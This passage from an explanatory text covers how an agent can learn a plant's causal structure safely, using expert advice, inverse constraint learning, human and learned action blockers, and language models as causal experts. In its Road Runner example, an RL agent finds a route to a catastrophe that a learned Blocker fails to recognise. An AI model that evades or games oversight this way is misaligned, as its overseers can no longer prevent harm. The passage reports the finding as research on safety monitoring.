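Some experts can say how they think the whole plant works. *Active causal structure learning with advice* (Choo, Gouleakis and Bhattacharyya, 2023) studies an agent that receives a guess at the whole causal graph but doesn't know how accurate the guess is. The paper assumes that there are no hidden common causes and that the guess is in the same Markov equivalence class as the true graph.

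The agent starts with the single-variable experiments that would confirm the guessed graph. If the guess is right, the agent finishes with as few experiments as possible. If the guess is wrong, the agent hasn't wasted much, because the number of experiments needed to confirm a graph differs by at most a factor of two within a class. In that case, it searches outward from the variables it has just set until it knows which way every arrow points.

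The total number of experiments is at most of order max{1, log ψ} times the number needed to confirm the true graph. Here ψ measures the error in the advice by counting the variables whose arrows are still uncertain in the area that the agent has to search. It is zero for a perfect guess and never more than the number of variables n, so even with terrible advice, the agent needs at most a constant factor more experiments than with none.

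In a chain, the expert is in effect guessing which variable comes first. A guess that is off by 100 places requires roughly twice as many experiments as one that is off by 10, because log 100 is twice log 10. In a simulation on one graph with about 1.4 million members in its class, advice reduced the number of experiments if it was better than about 40% of the possible guesses.

These figures count experiments, and bad advice can do more harm than they show if we count leaks instead. In the earlier plant with pressure in the middle, setting pressure causes 8 leaks and setting any other variable causes 1. Suppose coolant flow drives pressure, but the expert thinks pressure drives everything. The agent sets pressure to confirm this, sees that coolant flow doesn't respond, and so learns the whole graph in one experiment. That experiment causes 8 leaks, while correct advice would have led to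 an experiment that causes 1.

### Learning from what people avoid

Operators who can't list the dangers may still reveal them by how they run the plant. An agent can look for settings that would have earned more but that the operators never used, and infer that something is wrong with those settings. Researchers call this *inverse constraint learning*.

The method reveals what people avoid, but not why. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that an agent learning this way recovers the set of states from which failure is unavoidable, which is larger than the set of failures themselves. Suppose the seals burst at 9 bar, and the operators can't bring the pressure down in time once it passes 8. Careful operators stay below 8, so the agent learns to do the same.

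That rule is right until someone changes the equipment. With a faster relief valve, 8.5 bar might be safe, but the agent would still avoid it. With a slower one, even 7.5 bar might be too high, but the agent would think it was safe. An agent that knew about the seals could work out the new limit in either case.

The inference also relies on knowing what the operators were trying to achieve, an assumption that *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states explicitly. If operators avoid 7 bar because it wears out an expensive pump, and the agent doesn't know about the pump, it will conclude that 7 bar is dangerous. If a setting is both dangerous and unprofitable, the operators' behavior gives no evidence of the danger, because they had no reason to use that setting anyway. The agent would then have no warning if a new goal made the setting attractive.

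### Blocking dangerous actions

A supervisor can watch every action and stop the dangerous ones before they take effect, whereas a mentor waits for the agent to ask for help. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried this in *Trial without Error* with agents learning three Atari games. In each game they defined one outcome as a catastrophe, such as shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders. For about four and a half hours, a person watched every frame, replaced each catastrophic action with a safe one, and gave the agent a penalty. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate the person and took over.

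Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With blocking, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. A blocked action never takes effect, so the Blocker for Pong could learn from about 120 attempted catastrophes without any of them happening.

Agents that received large penalties for catastrophes but were never blocked from causing them kept doing so at a low rate indefinitely. In Pong, Saunders and colleagues traced this to forgetting. Once the agent stopped causing catastrophes, it gradually lost what it had learned about them and had to cause another to relearn it.

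The Blocker worked less well in the third game, Road Runner. The catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, but the agent could earn extra points by dying at the right moment and replaying part of that level. The first Blocker stopped the usual way of dying for points. After 16 million frames, the agent discovered that it could wait in the top right corner to be killed, which the Blocker didn't classify as dangerous. The death rate rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's training data, which cut the average death rate from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. This was 50 times lower than without oversight, but still about 100 deaths per million frames.

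Human time is the other constraint. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

time per frame × frames per attempted catastrophe × attempted catastrophes needed.

For Pong, a person had to watch the agent for a little over four hours (0.8 seconds per frame × 166 frames per attempted catastrophe × 120 examples). A safer agent has to be watched for longer because it attempts catastrophes less often. If it attempted one only about every 100,000 frames, collecting 120 examples would take 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a harder game, the estimate was at least a year.

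They also chose only catastrophes that a person could prevent at the last moment. Someone watching the plant could stop the agent from opening the wrong valve, but not from making a small error that softens a seal hours later.

*UniIntervene++* (2026) notes that existing robotics systems generally rely on a human operator to watch the robot, decide when to step in and choose the correction. It proposes giving these jobs to a second learning agent, with the human as a backup. But a learned supervisor can miss dangers unlike those in its training data, as happened in Road Runner.

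### Language models as experts

A language model is trained on far more text about chemical plants than any engineer has read, and it can produce a warning list or a causal graph in seconds. Early tests had excellent results, but many used well-known graphs that were probably in the models' training data. In *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the name and variable list of each of six standard test graphs. It reproduced every arrow in three of them.

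They then collected four graphs that experts had drawn up more recently and asked models trained on older data to reconstruct them. Precision is the share of the model's arrows that are correct, and recall is the share of the true arrows that it finds. F1 combines the two, and a perfect score is 1. The better of two methods that used only a language model got these results:

| Graph | Precision | Recall | F1 |
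|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 in the lungs | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Bus delays in Sweden | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| COVID-19 complications (63 variables) | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

On an old graph about as large as the first three, the same method had scored 0.93. These models are several generations old, and newer ones probably contain more knowledge. In the top row, nine out of ten of the model's arrows were right, but it missed more than half of the real ones. This matters for safety because a warning list with a recall of 0.45 would leave about 27 of the 50 harmful actions for the agent to find by causing harm.

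The model's failure to mention an arrow is therefore weak evidence that the arrow doesn't exist. Srivastava and colleagues combined the model's graph with a standard algorithm that learns from passive data, and recall on the first graph rose from 0.45 to 0.80, though precision fell to 0.64. In a separate test of this combination, recall fell from 0.70 to 0.48 when they also made the algorithm rule out three quarters of the arrows that the model hadn't mentioned. When human experts supplied the list of impossible arrows for the Swedish buses, precision improved and recall didn't fall.

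In *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), all four models also did significantly worse on causal questions written from recent text than on older question sets. Models can still make many errors when they are given the relevant document. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025), models had to extract causal relationships from academic writing, and the best had an average F1 of 0.535.

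There is also evidence that language models do more than repeat memorized answers. *DMCD* (2026) had a language model draft a causal graph from descriptions of the variables, then checked the draft against data. In a test on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant, a series of probes found no sign that the model had memorized the answer. The model seemed to rely on what the descriptions meant.

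A correct warning helps an agent avoid leaks about as much whether it comes from memory or from reasoning. But memorization inflates test scores, which makes them a poor guide to how the model will do on a new plant. If nobody has written about a loose pipe joint, the model could not identify it from memory or from the names of the variables.

### Models that choose their own experiments

A language model can also suggest which experiment to run. A wrong belief then wastes time but doesn't end up in the final graph. *Can Large Language Models Help Experimental Design for Causal Discovery?* (2025) uses a model's general knowledge to pick the first variables to set, when there is too little data for statistical methods to choose well. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) argues for giving the language model a much smaller role. In its method, a separate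 statistical procedure selects each experiment and weighs the competing graphs, and the language model only answers yes-or-no questions.

Part of the case for a smaller role is that many models choose experiments poorly. In the test by Samiei and colleagues with four objects and a machine, the solver had to name both the right objects and the rule. Under an "or" rule, either of two objects switched the machine on, and under an "and" rule it needed both:

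| Solver | Solved, "or" rule | Solved, "and" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Human adults | 48 of 51 | 34 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | 24 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 24 of 24 | 8 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 18 of 24 | 6 of 24 |

GPT-5 did better than the average adult, so not all models have this weakness. It is dangerous in models that do, because many industrial accidents require two conditions at once. If the plant leaks only when the vent is open and the pressure is high, an agent that expects a single cause may blame the vent alone and keep using high pressure with another setting that has the same effect as opening the vent.

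Models also tend to look for confirmation. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) had models discover hidden rules by proposing test cases, and measured how often a test refuted the model's wrong guess. The rate ranged from 18% for Llama-4-Maverick to 59% for GPT-OSS-20B, with GPT-5.2-Chat at just under 50%. Models that mostly tested cases fitting their own guess had the lowest rates. But models don't share every human bias. When an effect has two possible causes, learning that one is present makes the other less likely, and *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) found that most models make this adjustment more strongly than people do.

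In the plant, looking for confirmation can cause leaks as well as waste time. Suppose the agent believes that leaks happen only at high pressure, but an open vent can also cause them. Each further test at high pressure risks another leak, and every leak seems to support the belief. A run at low pressure with the vent open could prove it wrong.
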